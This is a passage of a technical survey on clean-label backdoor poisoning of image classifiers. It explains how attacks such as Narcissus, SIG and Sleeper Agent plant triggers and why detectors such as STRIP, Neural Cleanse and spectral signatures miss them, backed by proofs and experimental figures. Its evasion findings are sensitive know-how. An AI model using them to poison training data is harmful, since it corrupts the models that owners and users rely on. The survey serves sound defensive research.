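*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) tested the role of trigger strength more directly by training a network to respond less reliably to its trigger. With the original strong backdoor, triggered inputs had clearly lower entropy than clean ones. With the weakened backdoor, the two groups' entropies overlapped, and the trigger quickly lost its effect as the blending became stronger. This matters for clean-label attacks because they also tend to be weaker, even when the attacker has not planned to evade STRIP.

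The form of the trigger can have a similar effect. *When the World Lies* (2026) adapted STRIP to world models, networks that predict how an environment will change so that a controller can plan its actions. The adapted test compared the actions chosen for different blends. Its AUROC was 1.00 when the trigger was a patch, but only 0.72 when the trigger was a pattern added to the image. Blending the representations instead of the images raised the second figure to 1.00, so the representations still contained the information needed to detect the trigger, and blending pixels had obscured it.

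Qi and colleagues go further, writing that the low-entropy assumption fails for many attacks whose triggers are not confined to one spot. The Hello Kitty test is a counterexample, though the narrow gap between clean and triggered images suggests the result could easily have gone the other way. A clean-label trigger such as the brightness ramp is both faint and spread out, but we can't predict a miss from those properties without also knowing how strongly the network responds to the trigger.

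Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4×4 pixels to 16×16. Once it grew beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image, the target class's anomaly index fell below 2. The detection limit was about 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face-recognition network with 1,283 classes. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a network that distinguishes more classes needs a larger change to send every image to a clean class, so a larger trigger still stands out as small.

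A trigger can have a large mask size without being conspicuous. An opaque 4×4 square has a mask size of 16. A pattern blended at 10% strength into all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 image has a mask size of about 102, although a person might hardly see it. Neural Cleanse could still succeed if the network responded to a small part of the pattern, but the attacker's trigger no longer guarantees that a small mask exists. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) tested three established trigger-reconstruction methods and found that some did poorly against large triggers, such as a sine wave spread over the image. It also warns against judging such methods by overall accuracy. Most classes in a backdoored network are clean, so a detector can miss the target class and still classify nearly all classes correctly.

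Whether a mask counts as small also depends on what else the search finds. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, note that even clean networks are vulnerable to accidental patterns that send many images to the wrong class. The search can find one of these instead of the planted trigger, and Neural Cleanse often failed to detect attacks on their smaller models. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses such a pattern as the trigger, and Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2.

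Natural patterns can cause false alarms too. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which also searches for triggers, wrongly flagged the digit 8 because small additions can make other digits look like an 8. An attacker can also make infected classes harder to single out by planting backdoors for many classes. When Wang and colleagues did this for more than 8 of 43 traffic signs, small masks became too common to count as outliers, although each infected class still had a smaller mask than any clean one.

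Pang and colleagues' results show that the two detectors can disagree about the same attack. The attack that tuned the network and trigger together was the easiest for STRIP, which caught 99% of its inputs, but Neural Cleanse missed it, with an index of 1.66. Neural Cleanse clearly detected BadNets, with an index of 3.08, while STRIP caught 7% of its inputs. A defender who ran only one detector would have misjudged one of these attacks.

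STRIP can be unreliable when a trigger works only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that turned images from seven source classes into horses. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. To train such a backdoor, an attacker also has to include triggered images from the other classes with their correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to the trigger only when it appears with source-class content. STRIP's blending can dilute that content even if the trigger survives. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs still differed, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender with only clean images to set the threshold could not rely on STRIP.

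Neural Cleanse has a similar problem, because it looks for one pattern that works on images from all classes. Wang and colleagues proposed searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and this found a backdoor they had planted for one pair of digits. With *N* classes, the full search takes about *N* times as long as the standard one, which already took 5.2 hours on the network with 1,283 classes. Clean-label attacks are often restricted to particular source classes, as in the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues.

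**Existing at all.** Triggerless targeted poisoning gives neither detector a trigger to find.

Wrong labels alone do little to help these detectors. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) studies the reverse of a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned image is unaltered but mislabelled. The trigger consists of natural image features at particular intensities, so it covers the whole image and changes from one input to the next. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored networks anomaly indices below 2, similar to those of clean networks, and STRIP measured similar entropies for inputs with and without the trigger.

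## Experiments on what the wrong label contributes to an attack

Turner and colleagues tested whether the BadNets attack still works when every label is correct. They stamped a black-and-white pattern in the corner of CIFAR-10 images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels unchanged. About 75 poisoned images had been enough to plant the backdoor when the labels were wrong, but with correct labels the attack was ineffective below 300. Even with 1,250, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

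Turner and colleagues were not surprised by this, because the network can recognise a bird without the trigger. Yang and colleagues write that the trigger must "compete with benign target-class semantics", meaning the features that already identify the picture as a bird.

### The same trigger with wrong and correct labels

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, ran the comparison in both directions on CIFAR-10, with "bird" as the target class. They took three established dirty-label attacks and made a clean-label version of each by putting the same trigger on the same number of birds. BadNets uses a patch, Blend mixes a pattern into the image at partial strength, and Smooth uses a pattern without the fine detail that some detectors look for. The attack success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

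| Trigger | Poisons | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25 | 88.1% | 2.6% |
| Blend | 25 | 78.0% | 1.4% |
| Smooth | 400 | 90.1% | 12.7% |

A network trained on clean data assigned 0.4% of the triggered images to the target class, so the first two clean-label attacks barely worked. Comparing mislabelled with correctly labelled poisons comes close to isolating the effect of the wrong label, because the trigger, the number of poisons and the training procedure stay the same. However, the images also differ, since the mislabelled poisons come from other classes and the correctly labelled ones are all birds.

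Wrong labels did not guarantee success either. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 BadNets poisons among 100,000 images gave a success rate below 0.4%, whether their labels were right or wrong. The same was true of three poisons in a collection of celebrity faces, where the BadNets patch never worked. With so few poisons, the network may not learn the trigger however they are labelled.

A backdoor attack can succeed even when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put a BadNets patch on randomly chosen, correctly labelled images from one CIFAR-10 class. The attack success rate was 31% when they altered 5% of the class, 45% at 10% and 78% at 20%. Turner and colleagues got much lower success rates for most classes, even at 25%. However, Nguyen and colleagues tried only one CIFAR-10 target class, which may have been easy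 to attack, and the training also differed between the two studies. On traffic signs, the same method reached only about 6% success at all three poisoning rates, though the poisoned images made up a smaller share of that dataset.

An attacker can also make up for correct labels by altering most of the class. Zeng and colleagues found that the clean-label versions of BadNets and Blend succeeded more than 90% of the time when about 70% of the birds were poisoned, but the network's accuracy on ordinary birds had by then fallen from 94% to around 85%, which its owner might notice. When Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire class, the network relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every image of that class that lacked it. According to Barni and colleagues, a clean-label attacker needs the network to treat the trigger as sufficient evidence for the target class, but not as necessary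 evidence.

### Two things that a wrong label does

The first effect of a wrong label is to make the network change more. Networks learn by adjusting their weights to reduce the loss, and poorly classified examples usually cause larger adjustments. For cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the network's raw score for the given label is

−(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to that label. If the network already gives "bird" a probability of 99% for a triggered bird, the size of this derivative is 0.01. If it gives "bird" 1% for a triggered truck with that label, the size is 0.99, which is 99 times as large.

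The network cannot reduce this loss by classifying all trucks as birds, because the training set contains thousands of ordinary trucks labelled "truck". It could reduce the loss by memorising the poisoned images one by one, but the trigger is a single feature that accounts for all their labels.

The wrong label's second effect is to train the network to follow the trigger when the rest of the image shows a different class. A truck image with the trigger and the label "bird" trains the network to classify the image as a bird despite the truck, which is what the attacker wants at test time. A bird image with the trigger and the label "bird" has no such conflict, so the network may learn that the trigger is a sign of birds but still give more weight to a truck when both are present.

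Turner and colleagues have some evidence that this second effect matters. They added random noise to correctly labelled images of dogs before applying the trigger, which made the dogs harder to recognise. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. If the attack needed only to stop the network from using the dog's features, heavy noise should have worked well, because it left almost nothing but the trigger to learn from. They suggest that a network trained on very noisy images learns to use the trigger when the image has no clear content, and then ignores it when the image clearly shows a truck.

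This second effect matters most for STRIP and Neural Cleanse, which work only if the trigger can override the other content in an image. Spectral signatures and activation clustering can work with a weaker trigger, since a poisoned example can stand out in representation space even if the trigger can't make the model classify a truck as a bird.

Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of difficulty by changing only which images they poisoned, while keeping the trigger, the correct labels and the number of poisons the same. They put the trigger on the images in the target class that least resembled the others, which they found with a pretrained network. With the BadNets patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 class, this raised the attack success rate from 31% with random selection to between 86% and 90%, depending on the pretrained network. Most of the random attack's weakness therefore came from poisoning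 images that were easy to classify. The effect was much smaller on traffic signs, where the best success rate with the patch was 21%. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) applies the same reasoning to text, arguing that random selection has been good enough for dirty-label attacks but that a clean-label attacker can gain by choosing which examples to alter.

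An experiment in *HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the strength of the wrong label also affects detection. An ordinary label gives one class a probability of 100% and the rest zero. Ali and colleagues instead gave the target class 40% and divided the remainder among the other classes. They added a three-unit layer to the network so that they could plot its activations. With ordinary wrong labels, the poisons moved further from the clean images as training went on, but with softened labels, the poisons and clean images were mixed together. Ali and colleagues judged this by eye, and few datasets have softened labels, but the result fits the derivative above. A label that gives the target class a lower probability causes smaller changes in the network, so the poisons don't have to move as far from the other images.

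### How later attacks replace the wrong label

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks*, Guo (2023) sorts clean-label attacks by how they get the network to learn the trigger. Some weaken the features that identify the target class, some use a trigger designed to be easy to learn, and some move the poisoned samples towards another class in representation space.

Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, called the label-consistent attack, uses an ordinary patch as the trigger and alters each picture to make its content harder to classify. One version does this by raising another classifier's loss, and the other uses an image generator to shift the picture slightly towards another class. The loss-raising version was more effective, exceeding 50% success for half of the CIFAR-10 classes with only 75 poisoned images. Turner and colleagues think the difference comes from the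 conflict described above. The generator tends to produce blurry images with few clear features of any class, while the loss-raising changes add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn that the trigger outweighs them.

The attack therefore recreates both effects of a wrong label in a correctly labelled image. If those effects produce the detectors' signals, most of the signals should return.

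**A faint pattern over the whole image.** The attack by Barni and colleagues, which other researchers usually call SIG, leaves the image's content alone and adds a trigger that a person overlooks but a network can easily detect. For handwritten digits, the trigger is a ramp, a gradual change in brightness that gives a consistent signal because the background is almost uniform. Traffic signs have more texture, which would hide a ramp, so they used a wave pattern instead. The network learned the wave, but in many cases they had to make it considerably stronger at test time to change the network's decision. The network seems to recognise the trigger but not weigh it heavily against other content.

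Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger has a similar basis. The features that identify a bird vary from picture to picture, while the trigger is identical in every poisoned image. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation between images. This pattern needs far fewer poisoned images than the ramp, so a trigger that covers the whole image need not be weak.

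Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier triggers needed many poisons because they were unrelated to the target class. A network has to learn from scratch to connect a patch with birds, for example. For Narcissus, they searched for a faint pattern that makes a classifier more confident that pictures of birds are birds, which they describe as pointing "towards the inside" of the class. With 25 poisons, the attack worked on 97.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.2% for the label-consistent attack in the same test.

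Narcissus avoids competition between the trigger and the content because both are evidence for the same class. To the network, a bird with the trigger is an especially clear example of a bird. This should also leave a training-set detector with little to find. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe this type of trigger as strongly entangled with the features of the target class.

The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues makes a correctly labelled target-class image resemble a triggered source-class image in representation space. When the network learns to classify this image as the target class, the boundary between the classes moves, and many triggered source images end up on the target side.

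Saha and colleagues compared this attack with BadNets, using the same number of poisons for each. They retrained only the last layer of a network to distinguish two classes, then measured its accuracy on triggered source images, which is low when an attack works. With 100 poisons, accuracy was 43.7% for the hidden trigger and 42.4% for BadNets. With 400 poisons, it was 21.4% and 22.3%. In this setting, matching the representations worked about as well as using the wrong label. It worked less well when they retrained more layers, because the representations could then change.

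Sleeper Agent, by Souri and colleagues, is designed for networks trained from scratch. It first computes the direction of weight change (the gradient) that would make the network assign triggered source images to the target class. It then slightly alters correctly labelled images until training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction. The poisons therefore imitate the effect of a dirty-label attack without containing a wrong label or the trigger. On CIFAR-10, this worked on 85% of triggered source images with 500 poisons, but on only 25% with 50.

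Shafahi and colleagues apply the matching idea without a trigger, targeting one unaltered image, such as an airplane that the attacker wants classified as a frog. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a group of altered frog images surrounding the airplane in representation space. When the network adjusts its boundary to classify those images as frogs, it also classifies the airplane as a frog.

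### When a correct label looks wrong to a network

A person sees one of these altered frogs as a frog, but a network trained on clean data would classify it as an airplane because its representation lies among the airplanes. Ali and colleagues make the same distinction about the label-consistent attack, whose labels they call "consistent for a human observer but inconsistent for the targeted DNN" (deep neural network). "Clean-label" describes only what a person sees, so for a detector, some clean-label poisons are still mislabelled.

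This applies to the attacks that alter the content or match representations. SIG leaves the bird recognisable to both the person and the network, and Narcissus makes it more recognisable to the network. A detector could therefore easily find one clean-label attack and miss another, depending on how the images fit their labels in representation space, even though an annotator would approve every image's label.

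The network used for the test also matters. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the representations before and after training on a poison. When they retrained only the last layer, the representations could not move, so the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. When they retrained every layer, the boundary hardly changed. The earlier layers changed instead, and in the deeper layers the poison returned to the group of frogs. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both use a network trained on the suspect data, and that training may remove the gap these methods are meant to detect.

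Even when the layers are frozen, poisons near another class may not form a clear second group, because they can still fall within the natural spread of their own class. Saha and colleagues designed their poisons to lie close to triggered source images, but report little separation between the poisons and clean target-class images.

### Predicted signals

The table below lists the signals each attack should leave if this account is right. It assumes that the attack works, since STRIP and Neural Cleanse have nothing to detect in a network that has not learned a trigger. "High loss" is measured with a classifier trained on trusted images, as in the loss filter. "Second group" refers to representations in a network trained on the poisoned data. The last two columns cover STRIP on triggered inputs at deployment and Neural Cleanse.

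| Attack | High loss | Second group in the class | Low entropy under blending | Small universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, wrong labels | Yes | Yes, with enough poisons | Yes, if the trigger survives blending | Yes |
| BadNets, correct labels | No | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Label-consistent | Often, but without visible errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SIG | Little | Uncertain | Weak | No, the pattern covers the image |
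| Narcissus | No | Unlikely | Possible | No, the pattern covers the image |
| Hidden-trigger | Yes, if the classifier uses similar features | Possible with frozen layers | Possible for source-class inputs | Weak, since it favours one source class |
| Sleeper Agent | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possible for source-class inputs | Weak, since it favours one source class |
| Poison Frogs | Yes, if the classifier uses similar features | Unlikely when every layer is retrained | None | None |

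The entries for the hidden-trigger attack rest partly on a test by Saha and colleagues with 20 classes. The attack succeeded on 69% of triggered images when they chose one source class, but on only 31% when they tried to make it work for all 20 classes. Neural Cleanse's standard search needs a pattern that works on more than one class. For Sleeper Agent, the uncertainty about the training set comes from its use of gradient matching. Two images can have similar effects on the weights without having similar representations, so matching gradients does not determine where the poisons' representations lie.

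The label-consistent attack is the clearest test of whether detectors depend on the label. Its poisons look correctly labelled, but the network has to rely heavily on a small patch to classify them. Detectors should miss this attack if detection depends on visible labelling errors, but if it depends on how the network uses the trigger, Neural Cleanse and the methods that search representations should often catch it. Narcissus tests the opposite case, a strong backdoor whose trigger fits the target class. Training-set detectors should do worse on it, even when the attack succeeds on nearly every image.

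## Theory: when a correct label weakens the statistical signal

Spectral signatures ranks the examples in a class along the direction in which their representations vary most. It finds poisons only if that direction points roughly from the clean examples to the poisons. Whether it does depends on how far apart the two groups are and how widely the clean class spreads. Correct labels tend to bring the groups closer together, and even a modestly smaller distance can turn near-perfect detection into complete failure.

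### The separation lemma

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method must work. Let *ε* be the share of a class that consists of poisons (in their algorithm the same letter stood for a count). Let Δ be the difference between the mean representations of the clean examples and the poisons, and suppose that neither group has a variance above *σ*² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

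then a cut-off exists along the top direction *v* that fewer than a share *ε* of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share *ε* of the poisons fall short of. With 250 poisons in a class of 5,000, *ε* is 5%, and the two means have to be about 11*σ* apart. Even then, the guarantee allows the detector to miss 12 poisons and flag 237 clean examples.

The proof has three steps:

1. Along any direction *u* of length 1, the variance of the mixed class is the average variance within the groups plus a term for the gap between them: (1 − *ε*)Var_clean(*u*) + *ε*Var_poison(*u*) + *ε*(1 − *ε*)(*u* · Δ)².
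2. Along the line joining the two means, the gap alone contributes *ε*(1 − *ε*)‖Δ‖². The class varies most along *v*, so its variance there must be at least that large. Variance within the groups can supply no more than *σ*² of it, and the gap has to supply the rest. At the distance the lemma requires, this forces (*v* · Δ)² to be at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so *v* points largely towards the poisons.
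3. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits how many members of a group can lie far from its mean. At most a share *ε* can be more than *σ*/√*ε* away along a given direction. If the gap along *v* is wide enough, a cut-off fits between the two groups.

At *ε* = 5%, the clean and poisoned means are 10.95*σ* apart, with at least 9.95*σ* of that along *v*. The mean of the whole class is then 0.50*σ* from the clean mean and 9.45*σ* from the poisoned mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 95% of each group lies within 4.47*σ* of its own mean. A cut-off 4.97*σ* from the class mean therefore puts at least 95% of the clean examples on one side and at least 95% of the poisons on the other.

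The lemma describes whole distributions. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10, which raises the required distance to about 14*σ*. They also require the number of examples to grow with the number of dimensions divided by *ε*. Real classes have far fewer examples than this requires. Hayase and colleagues, for instance, worked with 5,000 images per class in 4,096 dimensions.

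The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection can still work at much shorter distances. Tran and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of these distances. Adding triggered planes to the birds moved the mean representation of the class by 6.2. If the class contained 500 planes and 5,000 birds, the means of the two groups were 11 times that distance apart, or about 68. The largest singular value for the birds alone, 1194, corresponds to a standard deviation (*σ*) of 1194/√5000, or about 17. The planes were therefore about 4*σ* from the birds, while the lemma requires more than 8*σ* at that poison share. The same calculation puts the triggered cars 5.6*σ* from the cats. The detector still removed 493 of the 500 planes and all 500 cars.

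### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what decides the outcome below the lemma's threshold. Suppose the representations of a clean class have a variance of 1 in one natural direction, perhaps the one that separates close-up birds from distant ones, and 0.25 in every other direction. Poisons make up 5% of the class. They have the same spread as the clean examples, but their mean is shifted by a distance *d* along one of the other directions. Since 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, the variance of the mixed class along the shift is

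0.25 + 0.0475*d*²

while the variance along the natural direction remains 1.

At *d* = 6, the variance along the shift is 1.96, so the top direction lies along the shift, where poisoned and clean images hardly overlap. At *d* = 3, that variance is 0.68, and the top direction follows the natural variation among the birds instead. Poisoned and clean images look alike in that direction, so the detector does no better than deleting images at random. The top direction switches between the two at a distance of just under 4.

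The poisons at *d* = 3 are still easy to separate from the clean examples along the direction of the shift, but the detector misses them because it examines a different direction. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the shift, so a cut-off halfway between their means is three standard deviations from each mean.

The poison share has a similar effect, since the gap adds less variance when there are fewer poisons. The table gives the distance at which the top direction switches to the poisons in this example, and the distance at which the lemma would guarantee detection with *σ* = 1:

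| Poisons in the class | Switch in the example | Guaranteed by the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| 2.5% | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 7.7 |

Hayase and colleagues found this pattern with single-pixel triggers. Spectral signatures eliminated the backdoor when there were 500 poisons but not when there were 250 or 125, even though all the poisons were mislabelled. A clean-label attack that uses few poisons could escape detection for the same reason, whether or not its correct labels also weaken the signal.

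### Why correct labels tend to shorten the distance

The lemma applies to any two groups that share a label, whether or not that label is correct. A correct label can therefore affect the result only by changing the distance between the groups or the spread within them.

In a dirty-label attack, both the trigger and the content separate the poisoned images from the rest of the class. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to randomly chosen, correctly labelled images of birds, only the trigger separates them from the other bird images.

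In the invented example, suppose the trigger shifts the poisons by 3 and the truck content shifts them by 5.2 at right angles to the trigger's shift. The total distance is √(3² + 5.2²), or about 6, and the detector finds the poisons. With correct labels, the distance falls to 3 and the detector misses them, even though the trigger's effect on the representation is unchanged. In practice, the trigger's contribution will probably shrink too, because the network relies on it less.

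An attacker can increase the distance between poisoned and clean examples again by distorting the content. The label-consistent attack does this and restores some of the content shift. Attacks that match representations also start with a large distance, but retraining every layer can reduce it. The distance therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Qi and colleagues trained two networks on the same type of attack, which was designed to keep poisoned and clean examples close together. The two groups were much more separate in a standard network with 11.2 million parameters than in a smaller one with 270,000.

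### Rescaling by the clean covariance

In the worked example, the detector fails at *d* = 3 because it compares raw variances. The clean class has a variance of 1 along the natural direction but only 0.25 along the shift, so a variance of 0.68 along the shift is unusually high even though it is below 1. Dividing the variance in each direction by its clean value gives 1/1 = 1 for the natural direction and 0.68/0.25 = 2.7 for the shift. The shift is now the top direction, and the detector can use it to find the poisons.

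A defender does not know the clean variances, because the class already contains the poisons. Dividing by the variances of the mixed class instead would make every direction look the same, because each ratio would be 1 (for example, 0.68/0.68). The defender needs an estimate of the clean variances that a small share of poisons cannot distort much.

This is the idea behind SPECTRE, the detector that Hayase and colleagues developed after finding that the poisons' signal is often in low-variance directions. For each class, it works as follows:

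1. Subtract the class mean from the representations and keep only the *k* directions with the most variance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust method, one that limits the influence of a small corrupted share.
3. Use these estimates to rescale the data so that the clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening.
4. Score each example by its distance from the estimated mean, giving more weight to directions that still have excess variance.
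5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the estimated number of poisons, and retrain.

SPECTRE keeps only *k* directions because robust estimation needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and 5,000 images are far too few for 4,096 dimensions. The estimate becomes unreliable if *k* is too large, but too small a value may lose the direction that separates the poisons. SPECTRE tries many values and chooses the one that gives the highest average score after whitening. In the worked example, *k* = 2 would be enough because the shift has the second-highest variance.

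The score for a whitened example *hᵢ* is

*τᵢ* = *hᵢ*ᵀ*Qhᵢ* / tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(4(*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1))

where *S* is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖*S*‖ is its largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix and tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. In the example, *S* has a variance of 2.7 along the shift and 1 elsewhere. The formula gives the shift a weight of e⁴, about 55, and every other direction a weight of 1. If the poisons lay in several directions, each with excess variance, the weights would cover them all. Spectral signatures would use only the top one.

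Wang, Hayase and colleagues analysed this kind of filter in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022). In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without sharing their data. The paper defines *ρ* as the distance between the clean and poisoned means after rescaling by the clean covariance. If the clean and poisoned representations both follow normal distributions, the filter sharply reduces the share of poisons once *ρ* exceeds a constant times √(log(1/*ε*) + *ξ*), where *ξ* is an upper bound, below 1, on the poisons' variance after the same rescaling.

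This requirement grows much more slowly than the lemma's as poisons become rarer. If the poison share falls from 5% to 0.05%, the distance the lemma requires increases tenfold, while √log(1/*ε*) increases by a factor of about 1.6. The gap adds roughly *ερ*² to the variance, and the robust estimate has an error of order *ε* log(1/*ε*), so the gap stands out once *ρ*² is some multiple of log(1/*ε*). Rescaling accounts for only part of the improvement. The result also relies on normal distributions, which have far fewer extreme values than Chebyshev's inequality allows for, and on a very large sample. Nobody has shown that the representations of real images meet these conditions.

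Rescaling doesn't help when a clean-label attack shifts the poisons along a direction in which clean examples already vary widely. Suppose the poisons in the worked example shift by 3 along the natural direction. This raises the variance there from 1 to 1.43, so the shift is immediately visible along the top direction. But a cut-off halfway between the clean and poisoned means is only 1.5 standard deviations from each. If both groups are normally distributed, about 317 of the 4,750 clean examples lie beyond it, more than the total number of poisons. Rescaling can't reduce this overlap, because the clean variance is already 1. Narcissus may come close to this case, since its trigger strengthens features that already identify the target class.

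### A perfect detector and an impossible task

The lemma and the analysis of SPECTRE concern particular methods. Two broader arguments, about what any detector could achieve, appear to contradict each other.

Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists. Their argument uses total variation distance, written TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. Le Cam's bound, a standard result in statistics, states that the lowest possible average of the false positive rate and the miss rate is

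½(1 − TV)

Pan and colleagues reason that adding a trigger moves an image outside the clean distribution. The clean and poisoned distributions then don't overlap, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1 and the lowest possible detection error is zero. They add the condition that poisons do not occur naturally in clean data.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the label "cat" unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat". The poisoned pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so they could have belonged to an unpoisoned dataset. An attacker may not need to alter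 the training data at all. They found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network answer "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 images more likely to be classified as deer.

Both arguments can be right because they concern detectors with different information. Suppose two datasets are identical, and 5% of the cats in each wear hats. An attacker added the hats to one dataset, while the hats in the other were in the original photos. A detector given only the data must return the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Le Cam's bound covers detectors chosen for a known pair of distributions. If clean cats never wear hats and all the poisons do, checking for a hat is a perfect detector. Each attack can therefore have a perfect detector even if no single detector works for all attacks.

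A trusted set gives the defender some information about the clean distribution, and Pan and colleagues use one to search for a good detector. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, examined how far such knowledge can go. They considered a simpler task, deciding whether a whole training set contains poisons, and assumed that the defender knows the clean distribution completely but not the attack. If the clean and poisoned distributions never overlap, detection is always possible. Once the attacker may use distributions that overlap by even a small amount *β*, so that TV is at least 1 − *β*, the number of training examples needed to guarantee an error rate of at most *α* against every such attack is at least about

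√(*β* · |*X*| · log(1/2*α*))

where |*X*| is the number of possible examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. With an overlap of 1% and an allowed error rate of 10%, the required number of training images has more than 3,600 digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

The square root comes from how soon the attacker's draws repeat an image. Suppose every image is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poisons from a random 1% of those images. Each poison could be a clean image, so the only sign of the attack is that some images occur more than once. Repeats become likely when the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of images in the attacker's set, just as shared birthdays become likely in a fairly small group.

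Pichler and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out detection in specific situations. The result is a worst case over all possible distributions, and in practice some natural images are far more likely than others. It does mean that a detector must rely on an assumption about the data or the attack, as Khaddaj and colleagues also conclude. Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on poisons forming a separate group, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small.

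Another defence that Khaddaj and colleagues discuss assumes that training on poisons does not make the network more accurate on clean examples. Trucks labelled "bird" fit this assumption well, but a correctly labelled bird with a trigger can still help the network recognise birds. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which doesn't depend on the label. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the network's output on other examples with it.

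### Whether clean and poisoned data overlap

The claim that a perfect detector exists assumes that clean and poisoned data never overlap. Two collections with no photograph in common meet this condition in a narrow sense. A list of the clean photographs separates them perfectly, but it can't be used to classify a new photograph. A lack of overlap guarantees that some rule separates the two groups, but not that a defender could learn it from the available data.

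The overlap also may not be zero. In two attacks, Tran and colleagues changed one pixel of a plane to grey and one pixel of a car to brown. They note that the grey pixel could be part of a cloud and the brown one dirt on the car, so either picture could occur in clean data. The label makes the plane example unusual, because clean data would rarely include that plane labelled "bird", and then only by mistake.

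A poisoned training example can differ from clean data in its image, its label or the combination of the two. A correct label matches the image, so only the image can show signs of the attack. How much this increases the overlap between poisoned and clean data depends on the trigger. A black-and-white patch in the corner of a bird picture would still be hard to explain as natural, but a faint brightness ramp could be ordinary lighting, and a hat could be ordinary clothing.

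*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural counterparts of most planted backdoors are widespread in networks trained on clean data, including small patches that work much like planted ones. This is weaker evidence of overlap than the cloud or the hat, because a pattern can make a network misclassify images without appearing in any of its training images. However, it does show that finding a working trigger in a network does not prove that someone poisoned the data.

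Even a limited overlap would make detection much less accurate. If TV is 0.9 instead of 1, Le Cam's bound implies that the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 10%. The best possible detector would then have to flag at least 475 of the 4,750 clean images in a class of 5,000 to catch all 250 poisons.

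## Tests of single detectors on clean-label attacks

Most tests of these detectors on clean-label attacks appear in papers that propose a new attack or a new defence. Researchers proposing an attack want existing detectors to miss it, and those proposing a defence want to outperform them, so neither group has much reason to look for the settings that suit an older detector best. These incentives don't make the results wrong, but they make it more important to check the test details, especially how many clean images the detector deleted and how well the attack worked.

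In *UltraClean*, Zhao and Lao (2023) made the broadest of these comparisons. To promote a filter that compares each training image with denoised copies of itself, they ran spectral signatures and STRIP on SIG, the label-consistent attack and the hidden-trigger attack. They conclude that the two older detectors work only against dirty-label attacks. However, their dirty-label experiments tested neither detector, and STRIP worked well on one of the three clean-label attacks.

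### Spectral signatures

The table shows what spectral signatures caught. Zhao and Lao copied the detection rates in the last row, for the hidden-trigger attack, from Saha and colleagues. One loss-raising version of the label-consistent attack limits the total change to an image, and the other limits the change to each pixel.

| Attack | Poisons in the target class | Poisons caught | Attack success before | Attack success after |
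|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, ten classes of traffic signs | 30% | 31% to 67% | 17% to 74% | 2% to 76% |
| Label-consistent on CIFAR-10, image generator | 40% | 52% | 83.0% | 98.0% |
| Label-consistent on CIFAR-10, loss-raising, total change limited | 40% | 81% | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| Label-consistent on CIFAR-10, loss-raising, each pixel limited | 40% | 70% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
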